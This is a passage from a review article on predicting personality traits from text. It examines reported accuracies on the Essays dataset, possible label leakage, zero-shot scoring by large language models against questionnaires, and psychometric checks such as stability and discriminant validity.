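Feeling against thinking held up best, and the remaining words make sense. Feeling types wrote "feel", "love", "happy" and smileys, while thinking types wrote "logic", "argument" and "physics". Kerz and colleagues' emotional features also had their highest importance score on this dimension, 45.1, compared with 21.3 for intuition against sensing. Emotion words therefore seem to be informative about one Myers-Briggs dimension. But a sentiment system's gain on Kaggle may come largely from that dimension or from type names, and the Big Five essays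 have neither.

The essays contain no such revealing words. Saeteros and colleagues compared how often each word appears in the two groups' texts and expressed the difference as a z-score, where values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. Some type names in the forum posts scored beyond 13, but no word that marked a high score on any trait in the essays reached 2. "Scared" and "stressed" scored about 1.4 for neuroticism.

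### Sixty per cent against eighty

Most teams get about 60% accuracy on Essays, which has no type names for models to use as clues, while a few report 80%. The table converts the average accuracies into correlations using the formula for evenly split labels.

| System | What it uses | Average score (%) | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumder and colleagues | word2vec, emotion filter | 58.0 | 0.25 |
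| Mehta and colleagues | BERT | 60.6 | 0.33 |
| Saeteros and colleagues | fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa | 61.4 | 0.35 |
| Kerz and colleagues | ten copies of BERT with lexicon features | 63.5 | 0.41 |
| Ramezani and colleagues | DBpedia graph with attention | 72.4 | 0.65 |
| Zhu and colleagues | word graph with emotion nodes | 80.9 | 0.83 |

Two more results belong to the lower group. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), which aims to give chatbots human-like personalities, retrained a RoBERTa classifier on these essays together with social media posts. The classifier's accuracy on the test essays stayed between 50% and 60%, and the paper concludes that the essays were a poor test of it. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) has a large language model answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire on the writer's behalf. Its macro-F1, which is close to accuracy when labels are evenly split, was 64.1%. This was 1.4 points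 above EERPD, the method that chooses its examples by emotion, and the lead on neuroticism was 5.7 points. Newer and far larger models have therefore added only a few points to what BERT achieved in 2020.

Accuracies of roughly 60% and 80% correspond to correlations of 0.33 and 0.81, which account for 11% and 66% of the variation in a trait. Schwartz and colleagues' models reached correlations of only 0.31 to 0.42, even with data from tens of thousands of Facebook users.

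### Where an earlier 80% came from

Zhu and colleagues' accuracy of 80.9% on Essays looked less surprising when they published it because their comparison also lists Ren and colleagues' sentiment model at 80.1%, less than one percentage point lower.

The 80.1% accuracy is probably for myPersonality. Kelvin and Utomo attribute it to that dataset, and the 6.04-point gain that Ren and colleagues report is consistent with an earlier system's 74.2% there. The best earlier average on Essays was around 60%, so the same gain would have given only about 66%. *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019), published two years before Ren and colleagues' paper, also cites a system with an average of 74.17%, and adding 6.04 points gives 80.21%.

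This is still an inference. If it is right, Zhu and colleagues improved on the earlier Essays results by about 20 points, not one.

Ji and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023), also compared a chat model against a best earlier result of about 80% on Essays. Di Cursi and colleagues traced that value to Zhu and colleagues and called it inflated. They consider about 60% representative and object that the studies with high accuracies don't report separate scores for the high and low labels. Such scores would be useful, but they cannot explain the 80%, because a model gains no accuracy by favouring one label when the labels are evenly split.

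### Luck, tuning and the choice of metric

Small test sets make accuracies unreliable. Ji and colleagues divided the 2,467 essays at random, with eight parts for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing, which leaves 247 test essays. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n essays is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 247, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.031, or about three points. Two teams testing equally good models on different random splits could easily report 57% and 63%.

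A gap of 20 points is more than six standard errors. The chance that a model with a true accuracy of 60% gets 80% on 247 essays is below one in a billion. Reporting only the best run inflates accuracy, but by much less than 20 points. For a single trait, the best of ten independent runs would be about five points too high on average, and the best of 100 about eight, which would raise 60% to 68%. The average over five traits would be inflated by as much only if a team picked the best run for each trait separately.

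Tuning settings on the test essays has a similar effect, and Saeteros and colleagues' results suggest its size. They chose their settings by performance on a validation set, where accuracy averaged 62.8%, and then measured 61.4% on essays not used in that choice. The largest drop was for agreeableness, from 63.6% to 59.0%. Reporting the validation results as test results would therefore have raised the reported accuracy by one or two points on average, and by up to five on a single trait. An extensive search might raise it more, but the gain would be limited in the same way as the gain from picking the best run.

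Comparing one model's accuracy with another's F1 could also mislead readers. A model that calls every student conscientious has an accuracy of 51% on Essays, but its F1 for the "high" label is 67% because its recall is perfect. A team that reports F1 for the "high" label only can therefore look much better than one that reports accuracy. With evenly split labels, though, a model with 60% accuracy can't have an F1 above about 71%.

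These effects can account for much of the spread between 58% and the high 60s. None of them reaches 80%.

### Labels that leak into the model

Leakage, which occurs when information about the test labels reaches the model during training, can produce errors of any size in measured accuracy. If leaked labels let a model classify half of the test essays correctly, and it got 60% of the others right, its measured accuracy would be 80%.

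This can happen when researchers cut essays into pieces. A typical essay of 726 words yields three fragments of up to 256 words. If a program randomly assigns 10% of the fragments to the test set and the rest to the training set, 99% of the test fragments will have at least one other fragment of the same essay in the training set. The model can then match a test fragment to its writer and copy the label, as it could with Christian and colleagues' Facebook statuses. Saeteros and colleagues also worked with fragments, but their accuracies show no sign of this problem.

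Fine-tuning can also leak test labels. Some systems first fine-tune a language model on personality labels, then freeze it and use its embeddings as input to a second network. If the first stage includes the test essays, the embeddings already encode their labels. A network can memorise a collection this small almost completely, as Majumder and colleagues' network did.

The newest system to report 80% uses such a two-stage design. Salmani Bajestani, Zendehbad and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive graph transformer*, report 80.27% on Essays. Their system works as follows:

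1. It fine-tunes all twelve layers of BERT on personality classification.
2. It looks up each word's polarity in SenticNet and marks words that pass a threshold of 0.65 as important.
3. An attention step lets the important words change the embeddings of the ordinary words, but not the reverse. The system then averages all the embeddings into one list of numbers.
4. Each student becomes a node in a graph. A small network decides which students to connect, and a graph network combines each student's numbers with those of their neighbours.

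If the threshold applies to signed polarity, only strongly positive words count as important and "hate" is treated as an ordinary word, which would be an odd choice for predicting neuroticism.

The larger concern is that test labels may have leaked into the system. This would happen in step 1 if the fine-tuning essays included test essays. It could also happen in step 4, because the team describes the graph as drawing on the subjects' "personality features" as well as their texts. If those features include the questionnaire labels of test students, the graph would tend to connect students with the same labels, and a node's label could be predicted from its neighbours. Neither leak has been established, but both are worth checking because the system's accuracy is 20 points above that of fine-tuned BERT.

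Sentiment is unlikely to explain Zhu and colleagues' result, because removing the emotion knowledge reduced their model's 20-point lead over ordinary BERT systems by only about four points.

### The case for the graph systems

There are good reasons to take the high scores of graph-based systems seriously. Ordinary BERT systems use only the words of the essay, while a DBpedia graph adds facts about the things a student mentions, so it can connect two students who write about different bands. Saeteros and colleagues attributed the large gap between their own result and Ramezani and colleagues' higher one to this difference in method, and did not suggest an error. Several teams have independently scored above 70% with graphs. Graph networks can also draw on the whole essay, whereas many BERT systems process only the first 512 tokens.

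The last advantage is probably small, because Saeteros and colleagues also used the complete essays and still got 61.4%. As for the outside knowledge, one can calculate how informative it would have to be. To raise a correlation of 0.33 to 0.81, a graph would need to supply a second predictor, unrelated to BERT's, with a correlation of

√(0.81² − 0.33²) ≈ 0.74

On its own, that predictor would be about 77% accurate. Lists of emotion words, grammar and topics reach 58% to 60% on the same essays, and it is hard to see why facts about the things students mention should reveal so much more. An accuracy of 77% would also be close to the agreement between two sittings of the questionnaire, even though many students write about everyday things like laundry and classes.

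The results in the low 70s are harder to judge. Reaching them would require a second predictor of about 0.56, which is still high, but a graph linking all the essays might pick up patterns among students that a model reading one essay at a time would miss. KGrAt-Net includes the test essays in its graph. This is legitimate as long as their labels stay hidden, but the system has to be rebuilt before it can classify a new student. Saeteros and colleagues note that its code is not public.

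For a student whose essay no model has seen, accuracy of 60% to 64% is therefore the best-supported estimate, and 80% is very probably too high. An easy test could settle this for any particular system. Researchers would shuffle the labels so that each student gets someone else's, then rerun the entire procedure, including fine-tuning and graph construction. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the essays, so a sound pipeline should score about 50%, and one that scores 70% is leaking labels.

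## Tests of general-purpose language models against questionnaire scores

In zero-shot scoring, a researcher names a trait, supplies a text and asks a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 for a score. This needs no labelled essays, so there is no training step in which the model could memorise their labels. It also needs no separate sentiment resource, because these models already treat "I don't hate it" differently from "I hate it". The Essays dataset is online with its labels, so a large model may have been pre-trained on it, but the modest results on Essays suggest that this helped little, if at all.

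### How a model scores a trait by instruction

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) used one of the simplest methods. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a person's Facebook posts in batches of 20 and asked the models to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, returning only the numbers. They ran each batch three times and averaged the results.

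The systems described so far learn the link between words and traits from labelled data. Fine-tuned BERT ranks "hate" as a sign of neuroticism because students who used it tended to score high on that trait. A zero-shot model has no such data and relies on what people have written about personality in general, including research findings and stereotypes. This probably makes it good at reproducing a person's public image. For example, Cao and Kosinski (2024) found in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* that GPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with the pooled ratings of 600 people.

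A zero-shot model also has no comparison group. Whether a student is "high" on neuroticism depends on how other students score, but the model processes one essay at a time. It can therefore rank people in the wrong order or rate nearly everyone too high or too low. Both errors affect yes-or-no labels, but only the first affects correlations.

### Yes-or-no answers in 135 tests

Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on Essays, myPersonality and PANDORA. A short prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a trait was present in the text. A longer one added a description of the trait, a list of typical characteristics, and adjectives for both ends of the scale. The short prompt gave 75 tests (five models, three datasets, five traits). The longer one gave 60 because the team left out GPT-4 to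 save time and money.

The models reached an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of at least 0.5 on both labels in only 13 of the 135 tests, most of them for openness or agreeableness. The best result was Mistral's F1 of about 0.6 on both labels for agreeableness in myPersonality, but that dataset has only about 250 people.

A given F1 score on both labels is harder to reach by chance on PANDORA than on Essays. A coin flip would average 0.5 on both labels in Essays, but only about 0.26 on the "high" label for conscientiousness in PANDORA, because only 18% of the texts have that label. The PANDORA texts are also single Reddit comments with a median length of 25 words, which is very little text for judging personality.

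With the short prompt, Phi-3 gave no usable answer for over 80% of the essays, while with the longer one it answered almost all of them. But the longer prompt also pushed answers towards "trait present", so the models found more of the high scorers and fewer of the low ones. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because it lists many characteristics that should lead to a "1" but only adjectives for a "0". A 700-word essay will usually match something in the longer list.

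The short prompts didn't fit the labels well either. The GPT-4 prompt defined "1" as "high or moderate" on a trait, but when the data is split evenly, about half of the people with moderate scores are labeled "low". The prompt for the smaller models was about the text's content instead of its writer. This reduced refusals but changed the question, since a student can write an anxious essay before an exam and still have a below-average neuroticism score.

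The team concluded that these models were not ready for the task. That conclusion applies to yes-or-no questions and fairly weak models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it was already old when the team tested it.

### Ranking students on the same essays

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, used the original questionnaire scores for 2,347 of the Essays students instead of the usual yes-or-no labels. Those labels compare each student with others who took the test in the same year, which is information a model doesn't have. They converted the scores to a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, asked GPT-4o for a score on the same scale, and averaged four runs.

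The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.29 for all five traits. (Later papers sometimes give the upper limit as 0.40, but in the original that figure comes from a meta-analysis of other methods.) Correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 correspond to an accuracy of 58% or 59% on evenly split labels, close to the 57.6% that GPT-3.5 reached without examples and slightly below the 60.6% that BERT reached with a classifier trained on over 2,000 labelled essays. Adding questionnaire items, adjectives or more detailed trait descriptions to the prompt hardly changed the results.

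GPT-4o ranked students on neuroticism about as well as on any other trait, but its scores were far too high on average. The students' average was −0.01, while GPT-4o's was 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so almost all of its scores were above zero. A program that counted every positive score as "high" would label nearly every student neurotic and be right about half the time. Under the basic prompt, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.283, the highest of the five traits.

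The bias toward answering "high" explains much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.27 with the questionnaire. If a researcher splits the scores at their median, accuracy is 59%. If the model instead answers "high" for nine students in ten, accuracy falls to about 54%. It then finds only 14% of the low scorers, so the F1 for "low" falls to 0.23. The model fails Di Cursi and colleagues' criterion even though it ranks the students no worse than before. Splitting the scores at their median would remove most of this bias, and it needs only a few hundred comparable texts and no labels.

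Personality doesn't seem easier to predict from newer essays. Le, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-TPoT*, used 5,810 essays that students wrote between 2015 and 2023, with scores from the 60-item BFI-2. They trained a small network on frozen embeddings and compared it with always predicting the average score. For openness, the network's average error was only slightly lower, at 0.515 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.520.

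They then compared every sentence with the questionnaire's items and gave more weight to sentences that resembled them. Errors fell to 0.503 for openness and from 0.652 to 0.608 for neuroticism, the largest improvement. If errors are roughly normal, a predictor with correlation r multiplies the average error by √(1 − r²), so these results correspond to correlations of about 0.25 and 0.36. The researchers argue that an essay can't cover everything in a 60-item questionnaire, since three quarters of the essays have fewer than 55 sentences, and those sentences may not be relevant to some of the items.

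### Facebook posts and tweets

Peters and Matz drew their 1,000 Facebook users from the full myPersonality collection. Each user had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. The researchers used the latest 200 updates from each person, about 3,400 words. The average correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). Without any labelled data, GPT-4 did slightly better than the models Schwartz and colleagues had trained on LIWC categories from the same collection, but usually worse than those they had trained on words, phrases and topics.

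More text helped, but most of the accuracy was already there after 20 updates, which is only about 340 words.

Both versions again got the average level of traits wrong, underestimating conscientiousness and agreeableness and overestimating neuroticism. The errors also differed by gender. Women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, but in GPT-4's scores the gap was about 0.9. Women also rated themselves higher on neuroticism, but GPT-4's scores showed no such difference. A company that used the raw scores would therefore treat men and women differently, and the correlations with self-reports would not reveal this because they were similar for both groups.

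Researchers often call such errors positivity bias, a term that covers both answering "present" too often, as Di Cursi and colleagues' models did, and giving flattering scores. Di Cursi and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-3 tended to assign high openness and low neuroticism. In contrast, GPT-4's scores for Facebook users were unflattering, as were GPT-4o's neuroticism scores for the students. The direction of the error seems to depend on the text and the prompt, so no single correction will work everywhere.

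A later study of Facebook posts found weaker correlations. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two years of posts by 1,214 Italian users to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even after averaging over both models, both years and ten runs of each prompt, they found correlations of only 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The abstract reports 0.18 to 0.31 because it corrects for measurement error in the questionnaire. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is 1 for a perfect measure. The questionnaire had two items per trait, and its reliability for agreeableness was only 0.32, so an observed 0.14 becomes 0.14/√0.32 ≈ 0.25.

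The corrected figures are a fair estimate of how well the models track the trait itself. The uncorrected figures measure how well the models predict people's questionnaire answers, and they are the right ones to compare with the accuracies on Essays. Marengo and colleagues also removed the effects of age and sex, which lowers the correlations if the models were using those cues.

For openness, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with questionnaire scores, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. The reported R² of 0.72 could easily mislead a reader because it compares the predictions with random guesses between 1 and 7, which are often far off, whereas R² usually measures the share of variation explained.

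Tweets gave the least reliable results. Piastra and Catellani also ran GPT-4o on tweets from 294 Twitter users, most of whom had supplied 100. Across traits and prompts, correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from −0.05 for openness to 0.28 for neuroticism. The typical error for openness was still only about a quarter of the scale, because most users rated themselves as open and GPT-4o gave nearly everyone a high score.

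GPT-4o also gave a confidence rating for each score. Its average confidence was about 0.79 for openness, where its scores were useless, and 0.70 for neuroticism, where they were best. With fewer tweets, the correlations with questionnaire scores fell towards zero, but the stated confidence stayed fairly high. Users therefore can't rely on its stated confidence to identify texts that are too short or uninformative.

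### Interviews, and chats written to bring out personality

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive assessment, which uses existing texts such as essays and posts, from active assessment, in which the model itself talks with the person.

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three kinds of 15-turn conversation with GPT-4. The chatbot had instructions to assess the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, to get to know the user, or simply to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards, GPT-4 scored the transcript and the participant filled in the 60-item BFI-2.

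Average correlations were 0.44 when the chatbot was assessing personality, 0.22 when it was getting acquainted and 0.12 when it was an assistant. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to about 65% accuracy on evenly split labels, and 0.12 to about 54%. Telling participants to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot however they liked made no significant difference. Each combination of chatbot role and instruction had fewer than 100 people, so the figures for single traits are rough.

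Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.44 must come from the conversations. A chatbot meant to measure conscientiousness can ask how someone plans their week, and the answer is a kind of self-report. Questionnaires are also self-reports, so it makes sense that these answers agree better with them. The 0.44 is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.12 of how much people's ordinary writing reveals about their personality.

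*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) extended active assessment by having each participant hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation was built around a question, such as how the participant had handled a recent mistake, and a second model then scored all 20 transcripts together. Correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The study had only 33 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

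The team also calls the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because their average scores did not differ significantly. But a study with so few people can easily miss a real difference. Similar averages also wouldn't show that the methods agree about individuals, because two tests can have the same average and rank people differently.

Interviews about other subjects gave a very different result. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 518 people in five earlier studies of stress. This is a different team from the one that linked words to SenticNet emotions. The participants were firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. They described the previous day and then talked about difficult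 or positive experiences, producing almost 3,000 words each on average.

GPT-5 mini, the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies, produced scores that correlated with self-reports at −0.03 for openness, 0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.09 for extraversion, 0.07 for agreeableness and −0.03 for neuroticism. Asking it to reason about emotional tone and wording first made almost no difference. Its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on a five-point scale, while guessing the group's average every time would have been off by about one point.

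The average zero-shot correlations, by type of text, were:

| Text | Study | Model | Questionnaire items | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided chats, 20 questions | Matšenas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0.46 |
| Chat set to assess personality | Peters, Cerf and Matz | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.44 |
| Facebook posts | Peters and Matz | GPT-4 | 100 | 0.31 |
| Student essays | Piastra and Catellani | GPT-4o | 44 or 60 for most students | 0.27 |
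| Chat to get acquainted | Peters, Cerf and Matz | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.22 |
| Facebook posts, Italian users | Marengo and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0.17 |
| Tweets | Piastra and Catellani | GPT-4o | 10 | 0.13 |
| Chat with an assistant | Peters, Cerf and Matz | GPT-4 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Interviews about stress | Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 10 | 0.01 |

Three of the four lowest results come from studies with a ten-item questionnaire, so part of the difference between types of text is due to the questionnaires. If a long questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and a short one 0.50, a correlation of 0.30 with the first becomes 0.30 × √(0.50/0.85) ≈ 0.23 with the second. That could explain much of the gap between the two Facebook studies. It can't explain the interview results, where there was almost no correlation. A person who has been asked about a frightening incident will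 talk about fear whatever their usual temperament, which may be why the model could infer so little from those transcripts.

Newer models haven't done consistently better, although the studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. On the same texts, GPT-4's average correlation was only 0.04 higher than GPT-3.5's, and the gain was not statistically significant for any trait. GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, is a small model for its generation, and far stronger models have appeared since. They may find cues that the tested models missed, but they can't recover information that a text doesn't contain.

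### Fine-tuning larger models on questionnaire scores

Training on labelled data usually works better than zero-shot prompting, but it reintroduces the risks of small samples and leakage. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* compared GPT-4o's zero-shot ratings with networks trained on frozen embeddings of PANDORA texts. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the trained networks did better. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study of Chinese counselling dialogues in which a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed a model with 110 billion parameters.

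Zhu and colleagues found a much larger improvement on their stress interviews when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.40 for neuroticism. For extraversion, the correlations were 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other. The correlation for openness remained negative in both.

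A correlation of 0.72 is suspiciously high for this questionnaire. Its reliability for conscientiousness was 0.69, so correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.72/√0.69 ≈ 0.87, which would be high even between two established questionnaires for the same trait.

The mixture of participants may explain this. The five groups answered different interview questions, so a model can easily distinguish a firefighter from a first-year student. If the groups also had different average scores, whether because of real differences or different scoring in the original studies, a model could predict well by recognising the group, without distinguishing one firefighter from another. The sample's averages for conscientiousness and agreeableness, 2.74 and 2.63, are unusually low, since people tend to rate themselves above the midpoint of 3 on both.

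A simple regression trained on embeddings from just 82 people reached a correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness, and adding more people made it worse. This also suggests that the regression learned to tell the five groups apart rather than to detect subtle word cues. Learning such cues normally takes thousands of people, as Schwartz and colleagues found, while 82 are easily enough to distinguish five groups. Reporting the correlations within each group would show which explanation is right.

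Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used a better questionnaire and a more uniform sample. About 1,400 adults aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area told their life stories in interviews averaging 2,513 words and completed a 240-item questionnaire. The team fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on overlapping pieces of the transcripts. They then froze it and trained a recurrent network to combine the pieces in order, with an attention mechanism that gave some pieces more weight.

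The system explained 30% of the variation in openness and conscientiousness, 43% in agreeableness, 50% in extraversion and 52% in neuroticism, equivalent to correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2, a newer model with a billion parameters that can process a whole interview at once, explained 25% of the variation in openness and 5% or less in each of the other traits. It had nearly memorised its training interviews, as networks have often done with Essays. In an earlier version of the study, *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse than always predicting the average.

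Life stories may well reveal more than an assigned essay, since they cover marriages, jobs and illnesses over four decades. The team kept each transcript out of both training stages when it was in the test set, which rules out the most obvious form of data leakage.

However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the small recurrent network applied to the fine-tuned embeddings. With the same embeddings, replacing it with a transformer cut the explained variation in neuroticism from 52% to 18%, and a plain feed-forward network reached 15%. It is unclear why this choice should matter so much. The two versions of the study also report different average neuroticism scores, 73.0 in the first and 89.4 in the second, but the best system's results are identical to two decimal places. Correlations of 0.7 from life stories are best treated as provisional until another team reproduces them.

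### Is there still a use for sentiment resources?

None of these studies measured the effect of adding lexicon scores to a large model's prompt, so the evidence is indirect. Large models don't do especially well on neuroticism, as they should if understanding emotional language were the main difficulty. GPT-4's correlation for neuroticism on Facebook posts was the second lowest of the five traits, and neuroticism had the lowest correlation in Marengo and colleagues' study. Choosing a prompt's examples by emotion, as the EERPD system did, also helped least with this trait.

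The problem seems to be that the emotion people express in a text only weakly reflects a lasting trait. GPT-4o found signs of negative emotion in nearly every student essay, and a lexicon that lists "worried" as a fear word would give it no new information. The model lacks a baseline for how much worry is normal in a 20-minute essay.

A prompt could include the result of a word count, for instance that a student's share of negative emotion words is one standard deviation above the average for such essays. This might reduce the zero-shot models' most obvious fault, the error in the level of their scores. It would improve their ranking of students less, because negative emotion words correlate only weakly with neuroticism.

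Questionnaire items have a better record than sentiment as a source of outside knowledge, at least in systems that train on labels. They helped Le and colleagues find the relevant sentences. *Ask, Answer, and Detect*, which trains a model to fill in a questionnaire on the writer's behalf, reports relative gains of 13.6% on the Kaggle posts and 19.7% on PANDORA over the best earlier systems it tested. Its introduction describes the emotion-based EmoPerso as the previous state of the art. However, the labels in both tests are Myers-Briggs types, and Piastra and Catellani found that simply adding questionnaire items to GPT-4o's prompt made almost no difference.

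Lexicons still have the advantage that anyone can check them. A model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of the word evidence behind zero-shot Big Five labels, includes a case in which a model's prediction from a student's introduction was correct but its explanation listed topics instead of features of the language. A model's scores can also change from run to run. Piastra and Catellani got slightly different scores each time, even with GPT-4o at its least random setting. A count of anger words is the same on every run, costs almost nothing, and doesn't require sending private writing to an outside company.

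## Psychometric studies: reliability, distinct traits, observers and new populations

Counting the words in the same essay twice gives the same result, but another essay by the same student may give a different one. If the two essays produce very different scores for neuroticism, at least one score is a poor guide to a lasting trait. Nearly all the experiments described so far compared one set of scores with one set of questionnaires, which can't reveal this problem. They measured convergent validity, which is how closely a new measure agrees with an established measure of the same trait.

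Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives people similar scores on different occasions, whether its scales for different traits measure different things, and whether friends and relatives agree with the results. They also check whether the scores relate to how people live, and whether the questionnaire works as well for one group as for another. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics* that researchers publish language models without such checks, which they would never skip for a questionnaire.

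One early project, *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014), did run most of the checks. It used data from 71,556 people in the myPersonality collection who had shared their Facebook status updates and written at least 1,000 words. It trained a model on the words, phrases and topics of 66,732 of these users and tested it on the other 4,824. Correlations between the model's scores and self-reports ranged from 0.35 (agreeableness and neuroticism) to 0.43 (openness). The average of 0.38 corresponds to about 62% accuracy on evenly split labels.

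### Scores from texts written months apart

Park's team split the test users' posts into four six-month periods and scored each separately, keeping only users who had written at least 1,000 words in that period. Scores from consecutive periods correlated at 0.76 for conscientiousness, 0.74 for openness, 0.72 for extraversion, 0.65 for agreeableness and 0.62 for neuroticism, an average of 0.70. Between the first and last periods, which were a year apart, the average fell to 0.61. When people take a personality questionnaire twice, their scores usually correlate at 0.65 to 0.85.

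Suppose the labels split each set of scores at its median. By the formula that converts correlations to accuracy, a correlation of 0.70 then means that one person in four would switch between "high" and "low" from one six-month period to the next. With a typical questionnaire, between 18% and 27% would switch.

Neuroticism was the least stable trait, as one would expect if the model partly picks up passing moods. But stability alone doesn't show that a score measures a trait. Hobbies, slang and home towns are stable too, so a user who posts about the same band for two years will get similar scores throughout, whether or not the band has anything to do with personality.

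In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) extracted five new traits from the words of 49,139 American Facebook users, without using a questionnaire. Four of the traits were fairly stable over time. The fifth, made up of words like "paste" and "repost", was not, and the team concluded that it mostly reflected being new to Facebook.

A newer study, *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, measured internal consistency, or how well the parts of a measure agree with one another. For traits predicted from language-model embeddings of Reddit comments, it reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.62 to 0.66 for the others. Alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, is 1 when the parts agree perfectly, and psychologists often want at least 0.7. The comparison with questionnaires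 is loose because an embedding has no separate items.

### One tone behind several scores

Discriminant validity is how far a measure of one trait stays distinct from measures of other traits. Park and colleagues tested it by correlating the five predicted scores with one another and doing the same for the questionnaire scores:

| Pair of traits | Questionnaire | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.44 |
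| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Neuroticism and extraversion | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.00 | −0.25 |

Across all ten pairs of traits, the average absolute correlation was 0.29 for the text-based scores and 0.19 for the questionnaire scores. The text-based scores for different traits therefore correlated with one another nearly as strongly as they did with the self-reports they were supposed to match (0.38).

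The team attributes this to several traits sharing the same positive and negative words. "Great" and "wonderful" raise the scores for both conscientiousness and agreeableness, while "damn" and "bullshit" lower both. The signs in the table fit this explanation, since the three traits that people consider desirable correlate positively with one another and negatively with neuroticism.

Suppose each predicted score combines a tone signal, common to all of them, with a part specific to the trait. If tone explains a share s of the variation in every score and the specific parts are unrelated, any two scores correlate at s, or at −s when one of them is neuroticism. Taking s as 0.37, the average for the six pairs without openness, someone whose posts are two standard deviations gloomier than average would score √0.37 × 2 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations low on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness,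 and equally high on neuroticism. An employer might count these scores as four separate warning signs, although all four would reflect the same gloomy tone.

This estimate is an upper limit because the same six pairs already overlap in the questionnaires, where they average 0.26. Some of that overlap may be real, and some may come from people who rate themselves kindly or harshly on everything.

Adding a sentiment resource could increase the overlap between trait predictions, because the program feeds the same tone values into all five. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the student essays, higher SenticNet polarity was weakly associated with higher conscientiousness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Benchmarks don't penalise the overlap because they score each trait separately. Park's team suggest leaving out the words that traits have in common, but expect this to lower accuracy.

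The text-based scores also covered each trait unevenly. The team compared the scores of 348 users with their results on a 336-item questionnaire that measured narrower characteristics within each trait. The text score for conscientiousness correlated at 0.29 with striving for achievement, but only at 0.14 with orderliness and 0.08 with cautiousness. It correlated more strongly than that with trust, at 0.23, even though trust belongs to agreeableness. These differences are rough because there were so few users, but they are consistent with the table.

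Models seem to separate similar concepts better when people write about them directly. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), 608 people described their harmony in life and satisfaction with life. Although questionnaires for the two correlate at 0.85, predictions from the harmony texts correlated at 0.74 with the harmony questionnaire and 0.61 with the satisfaction one. Predictions from the satisfaction texts did not distinguish the two (0.74 and 0.71).

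### Friends, partners and strangers

Comparing text-based scores with ratings by people who know the writer tests whether the scores capture more than the writer's self-image. Park and colleagues had Facebook friends' ratings for 745 test users. On average, the friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.32, and the text-based scores correlated with them at 0.39. This comparison favors the text-based scores, because the friends answered only two questions per trait. With longer questionnaires, friends' ratings usually correlate with self-reports at 0.40 to 0.60.

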